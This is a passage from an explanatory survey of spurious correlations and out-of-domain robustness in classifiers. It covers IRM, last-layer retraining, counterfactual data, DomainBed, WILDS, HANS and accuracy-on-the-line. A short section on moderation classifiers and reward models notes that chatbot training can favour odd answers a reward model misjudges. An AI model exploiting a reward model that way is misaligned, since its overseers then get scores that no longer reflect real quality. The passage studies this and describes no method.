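| IRM with matched features | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

The third row adds a penalty when images with the same label have different features in the two environments, which makes it harder for the network to encode the environment. The penalty nearly closed the gap to the grey images at the lowest setting but didn't help at the highest, where both versions of IRM did no better than random guessing.

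### Retraining only the last layer

IRM changes the whole network, so its successes don't show whether ordinary training failed to learn shape or learned it and then didn't use it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on data with a misleading correlation.
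2. Freeze every layer except the last, which computes a weighted sum of the network's features for each label.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one on a smaller dataset in which the correlation is absent.

The new layer can only reweight features that the network already computes, so if accuracy recovers, those features must contain enough information about the intended feature.

One test used digits in five classes (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on), each with its own colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and colour. When colour and class were uncorrelated, ordinary training scored 94.5%.

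| Training digits in the matching colour | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

At 95%, a network that got most digits wrong in its worst group had features good enough for 91.6% accuracy. The network represented the shapes, but its last layer gave them too little weight compared with colour.

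The last row calls for more caution. When colour always matches the class, a network can classify the training images without learning shapes, yet a new last layer still reached 77.3%. Filters that respond to strokes and edges may be useful for many tasks, even ones the network was never trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images made of two digits, one above the other. After its last layer was replaced, a network trained only to tell 0 from 1 could tell 7 from 9 with 92.5% accuracy. Some of the recovery on digits may therefore come from general-purpose features.

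They ran the same check with clothing or photographs of cars and trucks below the digit. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, features from a network trained on the whole image did better than features from the control network on all three datasets. The evidence that the network learned the intended feature is therefore strongest when the training data include some images whose digit doesn't match the label. This result also qualifies Shah and colleagues' earlier finding that networks ignore the harder half of joined images, because a network can compute a feature that has almost no influence on its answers.

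Kirichenko and colleagues studied a more natural case using Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. An ordinary network scored 73.8% on its worst group, but the same network scored 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. It could recognise the birds as long as the background didn't mislead it. Much of its knowledge of birds may have come from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

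The method also applies to the link between negation words and contradiction in MNLI. The researchers used BERT as the network and grouped the sentence pairs by label and by whether they contained a word such as "no" or "never". The table compares worst-group accuracy for methods that use different amounts of information about the groups. Just Train Twice uses a first network to find difficult examples and gives them more weight when training a second. Group DRO gives extra weight during training to the group with the highest loss.

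| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nowhere | 74.9 | 65.9 |
| Just Train Twice | validation set, to choose settings | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| New last layer | validation set, to choose settings and fit the layer | 92.9 | 74.7 |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 91.4 | 77.7 |

On MNLI, a new last layer narrowed the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 17 points to 7, while average accuracy fell by less than a point. Poor weighting was therefore a large part of this problem too, but the recovery was less complete than on Waterbirds. Group DRO can change every layer and did better on MNLI, which suggests that BERT's features were also part of the problem. However, it also used many more group labels, and pairs with a negation may simply be harder to classify.

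In some cases the last layer accounts for only a small part of the failure. When an object's shape and texture conflict, as in a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard ImageNet network follows shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the entire network on them raised it to 81.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted a last layer to reduce reliance on backgrounds. This barely helped on a test set of unusual renditions of objects, they explain, because backgrounds were not the main difference between those images and the training data. Repairing one shortcut does little for other kinds of unfamiliar input, which are better addressed by methods that add variety to the training images, such as random convolutions.

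Retraining the last layer can be hard in practice because someone must know the misleading feature, label it and collect enough examples of every combination of feature and class. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

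### Asking people to rewrite the training text

Researchers can recolour a digit without affecting its shape, but changing only the sentiment of a review is harder. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the description of a scene from "one of the worst ever" to "one of the wildest ever" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

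The method relies on workers keeping the words that don't express an opinion. In the original reviews, "horror" tends to appear with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones. A worker who makes a negative review of a horror film positive usually keeps the word "horror", so it then appears once with each label. After training on both the original and rewritten reviews, a simple word-weighting classifier no longer used such words as signs of sentiment.

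Kaushik and colleagues compared 3,400 original reviews with an equally large set of 1,700 originals and their revisions. The word-weighting classifier is a support vector machine (SVM). All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Classifier and training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, originals only | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
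| SVM, with revisions | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| Bi-LSTM, originals only | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| Bi-LSTM, with revisions | 81.5 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 68.7 | 86.2 |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, with revisions | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The last three columns are better evidence than the large gains on revised reviews, because their texts come from other sources, whereas workers wrote the training and test revisions under the same instructions. BERT gained about 4 or 5 points on the texts from other sources and lost about 2 on the original reviews. It had much less to gain than the Bi-LSTM, probably because its earlier training on a large body of text had already weakened some of the misleading associations.

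For NLI, the workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis of pairs from SNLI. Many hypotheses then appeared with several premises and different labels, so the label was harder to predict from the hypothesis alone. A classifier that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on an equally large mixture of original and revised pairs. With the same change in training data, BERT, which saw both sentences, improved from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with a revised premise, but fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on ordinary SNLI.

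Later tests of the NLI data were disappointing. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the same mixture and tested it out of domain on MNLI. The model did no better than when trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. Adding the revisions to the 1,700 original pairs helped, but so would adding any other pairs. The revised set was also less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

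RoBERTa did worse on negation after training on the mixture than after training on only the 1,700 original pairs. The test, by Naik and colleagues, adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. This is plausible, because Kaushik and colleagues list "no" among the words that workers most often inserted to turn an entailment into a contradiction. These workers seem to have repeated the habit that produced the original artifact, which was using negation to write contradictions.

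*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers a more general explanation. Suppose a worker turns an entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A classifier can learn from the pair that verbs matter, but every word that stayed the same looks irrelevant, including "two" in "two children". The classifier may then miss a contradiction that depends on changing "two" to "three". Joshi and He proved that, in a linear model, such incomplete edits can do more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal (measured by its squared strength).

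They tested this by sorting the edits into types and training RoBERTa on one type at a time, with 1,400 examples in each training set. Only about 200 of the roughly 6,900 NLI examples they sorted involved negation. On those, RoBERTa scored 69.3% after training on ordinary SNLI pairs but 55.0% after training on edits that only inserted words. In another test that kept the training set the same size, accuracy on MNLI rose as the edits became more varied.

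The failure of the NLI revisions is weak evidence against the diagnosis, because the edits reduced reliance on the correlations they broke but also introduced or strengthened others. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to revise reviews more freely and with more variety, and in some settings these revisions improved sentiment classifiers more than the hand-made edits did. Human revision is slow, at roughly five minutes per review and four per NLI sentence, and it depends on the workers' judgement of which words matter.

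### Methods that work without environment or group labels

People often don't know in advance which feature will mislead a network, so more recent methods try to find the environments themselves. Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, start from a network trained in the ordinary way on Colored MNIST. Their method has four steps:

1. Group the training images into eight clusters according to the network's internal features.
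2. Find the less common label in each cluster, and collect the images that have it.
3. Make a second, balanced set by adding equally many images with the more common label.
4. Train a new network with IRM, using the two sets as environments.

The clusters matched colour with a purity of 99.99% and matched the label 85.13% of the time, about as often as colour does. In each cluster, the images with the less common label were therefore nearly all digits in a misleading colour. With these environments, IRM reached 68.0% test accuracy, slightly more than the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported with the true environments.

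Most of that gain came from balancing the data. Ordinary training scored 65.7% on the balanced set, compared with 16.9% on the full training set. This agrees with the last-layer results, which also showed that a network learns to rely on shape once colour stops predicting the label. The choice of environments also mattered. When Le and colleagues built two environments by hand in which colour matched the label 10% and 90% of the time, IRM reached about 73%, as good as training on grey images.

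An older method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), looks for the split of the training data that most violates IRM's requirement for a given reference network. It scored 68.4% on Colored MNIST. The reference network must rely heavily on the misleading feature, so users usually stop its training early, and the stopping point needs careful tuning. On the three-colour dataset, Guo and colleagues found that EIIL scored 41% to 43%, less than IRM scored with the true environments.

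Two other recent papers also construct environments. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) groups training examples with the same clustering algorithm, because true environments are hard to obtain. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) adds a check that the input contains at least 0.05 nats (0.07 bits) of information about the environment, on the grounds that IRM-style penalties otherwise have nothing to act on. That can't be a general requirement, because IRM works on the original Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour and shape together carry only about 0.001 nats of information about its environment. IRM needs the relationship between colour and label to differ between environments.

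Methods of this kind replace environment labels with an assumption. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) states the usual one, that some features of the input have the same relationship to the label in every environment. This assumption doesn't identify those features. In the pooled Colored MNIST data, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and nothing in the data shows that colour is the unreliable feature. EIIL and the clustering method both assume that the feature an ordinary network relies on most is the wrong one.

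The assumption holds for Colored MNIST because its designers built the dataset to satisfy it. It would be risky for a sentiment classifier, where the dominant features are likely to be words such as "great" and "awful". Many reviews in which these words appear with the unexpected label negate them, so giving such reviews more weight could teach a network about negation. But others are sarcastic or mislabelled, and a method without further information treats them all alike.

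## How are out-of-domain benchmarks built, and what do they measure?

Several repairs for Colored MNIST worked partly because their settings were tuned on the test environment, which makes them hard to compare. A benchmark makes comparison fairer by fixing the training data, the test data and the scoring rule in advance. In an out-of-domain benchmark, the test data differ from the training data. Designers have altered test images, kept whole domains (another word for environments) out of training, used real differences between sources such as hospitals, and written sentences that expose one particular mistake.

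### Average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap

Suppose developers train a sentiment classifier on reviews from one website and test it on 1,000 reviews from another.

| Test reviews | Number | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negation | 800 | 768 | 96% |
| A negation that leaves the label unchanged | 150 | 138 | 92% |
| A negation that reverses the label | 50 | 14 | 28% |
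| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The average accuracy is 92% and the worst-group accuracy is 28%. The worst group makes up only 5% of the test, so the average would stay above 90% even if the classifier got every review in that group wrong. The 28% is also a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 12 points, because the group has only 50 reviews.

The gap is an in-domain reference score minus the out-of-domain score. If the classifier scores 95% on held-out reviews from the first website and 92% on reviews from the second, the gap is 3 points. But the second website's reviews might be harder for any classifier. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data where possible. If a classifier trained partly on the second website scores 93% on the same 1,000 reviews, the shift explains only about 1 point of the gap,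 and the other 2 come from harder reviews. *WILDS* gives the example of software that finds heads of wheat in photographs, which is harder wherever wheat grows densely.

### Altering the test images: MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer (2019) built *MNIST-C* by altering the MNIST test digits in 15 ways, including noise, blur, rotation, fog, a zigzag line across the digit and a vertical stripe of inverted pixels. They modelled it on ImageNet-C, a set of damaged photographs introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018). They started with 31 alterations, set the strength of each so that networks did worse but people could still read the digit, and then picked 15 that were realistic and caused different kinds of error. Inverting the whole image was not one of the 15, but they released it as an extra.

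A small convolutional network trained on ordinary MNIST scored 99.22% on clean digits and averaged 90.7% across the 15 alterations. The published average of 91.21% includes the clean digits. Two alterations caused more than half of the errors. Accuracy was 56.33% when the digit was off-centre and 67.17% when only its outlines remained, compared with 94% for the median alteration.

Mu and Gilmer also scored other networks relative to this one, which served as the baseline. For each alteration they calculated

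(network's error on altered digits − its error on clean digits) / (baseline's error on altered digits − baseline's error on clean digits)

The relative score divides a network's loss of accuracy under each alteration by the baseline's, averages these ratios and multiplies by 100, so the baseline scores 100 and higher is worse. One network was trained on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to fool it. It lost 19.6 points of accuracy on average, 2.3 times the baseline's 8.5, but its relative score was 449, about 4.5 times the baseline's. The score exaggerates the damage from alterations that hardly affect the baseline. Brightening, which lowered the baseline's accuracy by 1.9 points and the other network's by 53.8, accounts for 42% of the 449.

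The result is still striking because adversarial training is meant to make networks more robust. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work that found a reason. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so an adversarially trained network can learn to round each pixel to black or white, which removes tiny changes. Brightening the image could then push the background past the cut-off for white.

### Keeping whole domains out of training: DomainBed

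Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, which combines seven image datasets, each divided into domains. One contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Another is Colored MNIST, with its three environments as domains. The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep one domain for testing and train on the others.
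2. For each method, train networks with 20 random choices of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each weight adjustment or the strength of a penalty.
3. Pick one of the 20 by a fixed selection rule.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test domain, then repeat with each other domain as the test.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" trained 45,900 networks, repeating the whole study three times with new random choices. Under the best selection rule that used no test data, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets. Eight specialised methods, including IRM and Group DRO, averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any selection rule.

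Ordinary training also beat the best published averages on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. On the dataset with cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the previous best method. They suspect that a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning made the difference. The result suggests that some of the specialised methods' earlier success came from comparison with a weak baseline. It doesn't show that those methods are useless, since some might improve with the same treatment.

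*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021), which later used the benchmark, reports that the benchmark's released code doesn't reproduce the published results because it draws different hyperparameters. This probably matters little for the main finding, which held across three independent searches.

### Why the selection rule decides the ranking

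The Colored MNIST results depend almost entirely on step 3. The table shows accuracy in the environment where colour predicts the wrong label 90% of the time.

| How the network was chosen | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Best on held-out images from the training domains | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Best when each training domain in turn is left out | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Best on images from the test domain | 30.0 | 65.2 |

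Choosing the network with the highest accuracy on held-out training images fails because colour predicts the label better than shape does in those images. A network that follows shape scores lower and isn't chosen, even if IRM produces one. Leaving out one training domain at a time for validation doesn't help, because colour is a good predictor in both training domains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the third rule an oracle and limit it to 20 evaluations on the test domain per method. It shows that the candidates included a better network, but not how to identify it without test data.

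Leaving out a training domain to choose settings can favour bad ones. When the test environment is one where colour usually indicates the right label, the training data consist of another such environment and the reversed one. A network trained on only one of these learns to use colour in a way that is right just 10% to 20% of the time in the other. A network that has learned nothing scores higher, at about 50%. This probably explains why ordinary training scored about 46% in these test environments under this selection rule, compared with 73% under the first.

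Averages hide much of this. With the first rule, ordinary training scored 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0% on Colored MNIST. The average, 52.0%, looks like guessing. Under the oracle rule, IRM averaged 69.2% over all seven datasets and ordinary training averaged 68.9%, but without Colored MNIST, IRM was 1.8 points behind.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its hyperparameters. Any rule for choosing them assumes something about how the test data will relate to the training data, and nobody can check that assumption in advance.

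### Differences between real hospitals and cameras: WILDS

WILDS has ten datasets whose shifts arise in actual use, such as new hospitals, countries or customers. One of them, Camelyon17, has about 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue, taken from ten slides at each of five Dutch hospitals. Half of the images show a tumour, and the task is to decide whether a given image does. Images from three hospitals are used for training, those from the fourth for choosing settings, and those from the fifth for testing.

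After ordinary training, accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The gap between the training hospitals and the fifth was 22.9 points. To measure how much of this gap came from the shift, Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the shift explains at least about half of the gap. The rest could be because the fifth hospital's images are harder, or because one slide is too few to learn from.

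Hospitals stain tissue differently, and earlier research on similar data identified staining as the main source of variation. The problem and its remedy therefore resemble those for recoloured digits. Augmentation that varies the stain closed the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain performance on another version of the dataset.

The camera-trap dataset shows why the choice of metric matters. It contains 203,029 photographs from 323 motion-triggered cameras, and the classifier has to name the species or recognise that the picture is empty. Average accuracy fell only from 75.7% on familiar cameras to 71.6% on new ones. But about a third of all photographs are empty, and a few common animals account for many of the others. The official metric, macro F1, measures how reliably the classifier finds each species and weights all species equally, and it fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Average accuracy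 is a poor guide to performance on rare species, which ecologists often care about most.

IRM and Group DRO beat ordinary training on only one of the ten WILDS datasets, in line with DomainBed. In DomainBed, choosing settings with held-out images from the training domains gave better results than leaving out a domain, but in WILDS a separate validation domain, such as the fourth hospital, worked as well or better. Koh and colleagues suggest this may be because most of their datasets have many more domains, which differ less from one another.

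The size of the performance drops in WILDS is poor evidence of how often real shifts cause harm, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop. They left out a set of driving photographs because changes in weather, time and place didn't substantially affect object recognition. They also rejected a dataset of police stops in New York. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training on just the groups with the worst results didn't help. The data for those groups seemed to be noisier, so a shift was not the cause.

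### Sentences written to expose a mistake: HANS and contrast sets

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that a network trained on MNLI would learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. They designed their test set, HANS, around this rule and two narrower versions of it. It has 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The rule gives the right answer in half of the pairs and the wrong one in the other half. The table shows the accuracy on HANS of BERT trained on MNLI, where it scored 84%.

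| The premise supposedly entails | Example where this is wrong | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| any complete clause or phrase inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

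The six scores average 55%, close to the 50% that a program would get by always answering "entailment". The scores for each group are much more informative, because they show that BERT almost always gave the answer that the shortcut predicts.

People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Paid online workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study. Three linguists scored 97% on HANS. But the workers were about equally accurate on both halves of HANS, at 75% and 77%, so they weren't following the same rule as BERT.

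MNLI contains few training examples that would discourage BERT from using the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network could classify these 133 correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

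A contrast set is built from real test examples, whereas building HANS required a theory of what the network is doing wrong. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, usually the people who built a dataset, make small edits that typically change the right answer. The method resembles how Kaushik and colleagues rewrote film reviews, but the new examples are only for testing. The editors worked without seeing a model's answers, so that the test would not be tailored to one model's weaknesses.

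Gardner and colleagues made small edits to test examples from ten language datasets, usually changing the correct answer. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original examples to 84.2% on the edited ones, while people's accuracy went from 94.3% to 93.9%. The largest drop was on DROP, a set of reading questions that often require arithmetic, where a specialised model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2.

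They also report consistency, the share of sets in which the model labels the original and every edited version correctly. Consistency on the film reviews was 77.8%. If the 93.8% accuracy also holds for the reviews they edited, this is about as low as consistency could be with those two accuracies, so BERT hardly ever got both versions wrong. In about 22% of the pairs, then, it gave both reviews the same label although the edit had reversed the sentiment. This is the insensitive kind of error that a classifier makes when it ignores a negation.

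A low score on such a test is more conclusive than a high one. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", because nobody can write every possible edit. The same is true of HANS and of CheckList's templates. Researchers still use paired tests, such as the negated questions of Yoon and colleagues, to evaluate newer models.

### Does robustness to artificial changes carry over to natural ones?

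Many of these benchmarks test tasks with little practical use, such as reading digits with zigzags on them. The results would still be useful if networks that cope with artificial changes also coped with natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this with 204 networks that classify ImageNet photographs, under 213 test conditions. The artificial conditions included noise, blur, simulated weather and adversarial changes. The natural ones used unmodified images, such as a newly collected ImageNet test set, household objects in varied scenes, and neighbouring frames of a video.

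To make the comparison fair, they had to separate robustness from general accuracy. In their illustration, one network falls from 80% to 75% after a shift and another from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher final score but loses far more. They therefore define

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy expected from the ordinary test score

and estimate the expected value from 78 networks without special training for robustness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that networks with ordinary scores of 80% and 90% usually get 68% and 77% after the shift. The first network then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second of −1.

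Robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones only weakly at best, and most techniques designed to improve robustness gave none on the natural test sets. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

Adversarial training appeared to help with neighbouring video frames, where its average effective robustness was 6.7 points on one dataset. But these networks were less accurate to begin with. Taori and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered a standard network's accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points, so someone choosing a network for video would still prefer the standard one.

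Artificial shifts are still useful. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which training on artificially blurred images improved accuracy on photographs with real blur, so a benefit can carry over when the artificial change resembles the natural one. Artificial tests are also better for finding causes because they can change one factor at a time, while two hospitals differ in their patients, stains and scanners at once. But a score on one artificial change doesn't measure robustness in general, and the brightened digits showed that it may not even predict performance on another artificial change.

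Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question the realism of these benchmarks for a different reason, which is that someone who wanted to classify cartoons could most easily do so by labelling a few. They suggest medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities as better tasks. WILDS includes the hospital task.

### When the benchmark becomes training data

A test is out-of-domain only relative to a training set. Mu and Gilmer showed this by training their network further on altered digits. The table gives accuracy in percent.

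| Test digits | Clean digits only | Plus the 30 other alterations | Plus all 31 | Plus this alteration only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-centre | 56.3 | 87.4 | 96.9 | 99.1 |
| Outlines only | 67.2 | 74.0 | 95.7 | 99.1 |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Changed size | 96.0 | 85.4 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Average of all 15 | 90.7 | 92.2 | 97.5 | 99.1 |

A network trained on the same alteration it was tested on classified almost all the images correctly. Training on the 30 other alterations instead raised average accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on the inverted stripe by 16 points. A developer who trained a network on all the alterations in MNIST-C and reported 97.5% accuracy would therefore greatly overstate how well it handles a new alteration.

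When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like sentence pairs to the MNLI training data, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS. Its MNLI score barely moved, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so MNLI scores alone couldn't be used to tell a network that almost always followed the shortcut from one that had stopped.

To test whether BERT had learned more than the templates, researchers withheld some templates from training and tested it on those. It scored 96% on withheld sentences such as "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager", which entails "The lawyers advised the manager". But it scored 0% on withheld passives where "entailment" was correct, probably because all the passives in its training data had the opposite label. Withholding whole categories is a good way to check whether a model has learned more than the templates, but only if developers know what their training data contain. If they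 trained a model on much of the public internet, they may not know whether the data included a published benchmark.

### How much can one fixed shift show?

Even an uncontaminated benchmark covers only the shifts its designers chose. Camelyon17 has one test hospital, which Koh and colleagues selected because its images looked the most distinctive. If they had swapped the fourth and fifth hospitals, the reported loss might have been much smaller.

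The ranking of methods can also change from one hospital to the next. CORAL, which gives a network's features similar averages and spreads in every training domain, scored 86.2% at the fourth hospital, slightly above the 84.9% of ordinary training. At the fifth it scored 59.5%, almost 11 points below ordinary training. Results there also varied with random choices in training, and the standard deviation over ten runs was 6 to 8 points.

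Using more test domains makes a result depend less on the choice of any one domain. The camera-trap dataset has 48 randomly assigned test cameras, so its score is a better estimate of performance on a new camera of the same kind, but it is still a weak guide to performance on photographs from a phone or a drone. Koh and colleagues ask developers to make all their decisions on the validation domain and use the test domain only when they have finished, because repeated use would gradually fit methods to that domain.

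### Moderation classifiers and reward models

One WILDS dataset, CivilComments, tests the kind of classifier that websites use to find abusive comments. It groups comments by whether they are toxic and whether they mention one of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. A fine-tuned DistilBERT correctly classified 92.2% of all comments but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. Earlier research had found that such classifiers learn to associate mentions of certain demographic groups with toxicity. Group DRO raised the worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. Because the gap is between the average and one group, a website could have a large gap even if its users never changed.

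A high score on familiar data is weak evidence that such a classifier will keep people safe, because its inputs change in response to it. People who want to post abuse can reword it until it gets through. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, have a similar problem because the training favours whatever answers score highly, including unusual ones that the reward model never learned to judge. WILDS leaves out these feedback loops, and a fixed test set can at best sample the inputs that people or chatbots had already produced when its designers collected it.

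## Do higher ordinary scores or broader training data predict success after a shift?

No benchmark covers every shift, so developers would like to predict a classifier's performance under new shifts from something easier to check, such as its in-domain score or the variety of its training data. Each is a good predictor for some shifts and a poor or even misleading one for others.

### Accuracy on the line

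In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large convolutional networks, and compared their in-domain and out-of-domain scores. On many datasets, plotting one score against the other with both axes rescaled gave an almost straight line.

The new scale is the probit transformation, written Φ⁻¹. It converts an accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve's area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the high scores, where small differences matter most. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, and on the probit scale it is about eleven times as large a step as going from 50% to 51%.

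Each classifier is one point on the graph, and the fitted line is the one that runs closest to all the points:

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy) + offset

For classifiers trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection of the same kinds of picture, the slope was 0.77. With an invented offset of −0.10, the line gives these expectations:

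| In-domain accuracy | On the probit scale | 0.77 × probit − 0.10 | Expected accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 71% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.89 | 81% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.17 | 88% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.69 | 95% |

Effective robustness, the measure that Taori and colleagues used for natural shifts, is how far a classifier's accuracy after the shift lies above this line. A network that scores 90% in-domain and 84% after the shift has an effective robustness of about 3 points, because the line predicts 81%. A network that scores 95% and 88% has an effective robustness of zero, although it is more accurate on both tests.

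The line fitted the scores closely. R², the share of the variation in out-of-domain scores that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for 1,060 classifiers on CIFAR-10.2, 0.990 for 790 classifiers on photographs with artificial fog, and 0.984 for 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not above it. For shifts like these, the classifier with the best ordinary score is also the best choice for the new data. Yadav and Bottou similarly found that their digit classifiers kept almost the same ranking on the reconstructed MNIST digits.

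The line still lies below the diagonal, so accuracy falls even when the fall is predictable. To find out why, Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10, on both sets of small photographs. Their training gave these networks no advantage on the older set, and their results formed a second line, closer to the diagonal but still below it. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the newer photographs being harder for networks, though people do about equally well on both sets.

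### Why the two scores move together

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the line appears. Suppose that the inputs with label +1 form a bell-shaped cloud around a point μ, the inputs with label −1 form one around −μ, and both clouds have the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the accuracy

Φ(θ·μ / (σ|θ|))

where |θ| is the length of the list of weights, treated as an arrow. Now let a shift multiply μ by α, multiply the spread by γ, and also push the two clouds by an amount β in opposite ways along some random direction Δ. The accuracy after the shift satisfies

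Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-domain) + β θ·Δ / (γσ|θ|)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers but is tiny when the inputs have many dimensions, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to any weights chosen beforehand. With 100,000 dimensions, θ·Δ/|θ| is typically about 0.003.

Real photographs aren't distributed in bell-shaped clouds, so we can't prove much about them with this model. But it does show an important condition for the line to hold, that the shift must be unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If someone picks the shift's direction after looking at the weights, the second term can be large, and the classifiers' accuracies can stop following the line.

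### Loose lines

Some shifts showed no useful linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, networks with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each design over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, so the ordinary score was of very little use for predicting accuracy at the new hospital.

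Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. In the model of the two clouds, a possible reason is that ordinary random noise changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, but this noise changes each pixel independently. When the researchers used noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

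### When a better score means a worse result

On Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label in training and mispredicts it in the test, the relation can reverse. Imagine networks that differ only in how often they follow colour when colour and shape point to different labels. Let s be the share of these conflicts in which a network follows colour. From the proportions given earlier for the original dataset,

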